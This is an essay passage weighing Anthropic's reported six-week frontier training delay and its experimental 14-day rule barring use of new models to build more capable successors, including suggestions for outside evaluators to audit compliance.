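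How much the delay hurt Anthropic is harder to judge. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports a warning in the prospectus that safety measures may slow the company's progress against competitors and hurt its revenue. But Anthropic kept releasing products throughout the autumn, and continued small-scale research should recover some of the lost time. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Tech Trenches concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay.

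A much longer delay would be a harder test. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic must pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. That averages roughly $1 billion a week, whether or not the company is training a new model. This is the kind of heavy fixed cost that Collingridge warned against. But Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and it could use the idle computing power to serve Claude to paying customers.

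Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't limit the pace of frontier development on its own, apart from admitting outside evaluators, and that its business will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. The November measures go a little further than that reading suggests, since no rival had to match the delay, but they don't change the business plan he describes.

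### Fourteen days

The same essay announced Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait, during which staff may use a new frontier model for security and safety research but not to make its successors more capable.

This rule comes closer to passing the test than the delay does. It has a danger (fully automated self-improvement), a trigger (the end of training) and a definite action, and following it would not be very burdensome. The problem is again evidence. Tech Trenches notes that the exemption depends on where Anthropic itself draws the line between safety and capabilities research. Research on making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, might make it both safer and more useful. The blogger adds that the best argument against relying on such a rule came from Amodei, who wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

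Amodei was arguing for a law, but a voluntary trial can be useful before there is one. The essay suggests that an evaluator could judge which research counts as safety work. The evaluators already working inside Anthropic could record which research projects used each new model during its first 14 days and publish how many broke the rule. Anthropic could also tell them in advance when it plans to start its next large training run, so that someone outside the company would know if the date changed.
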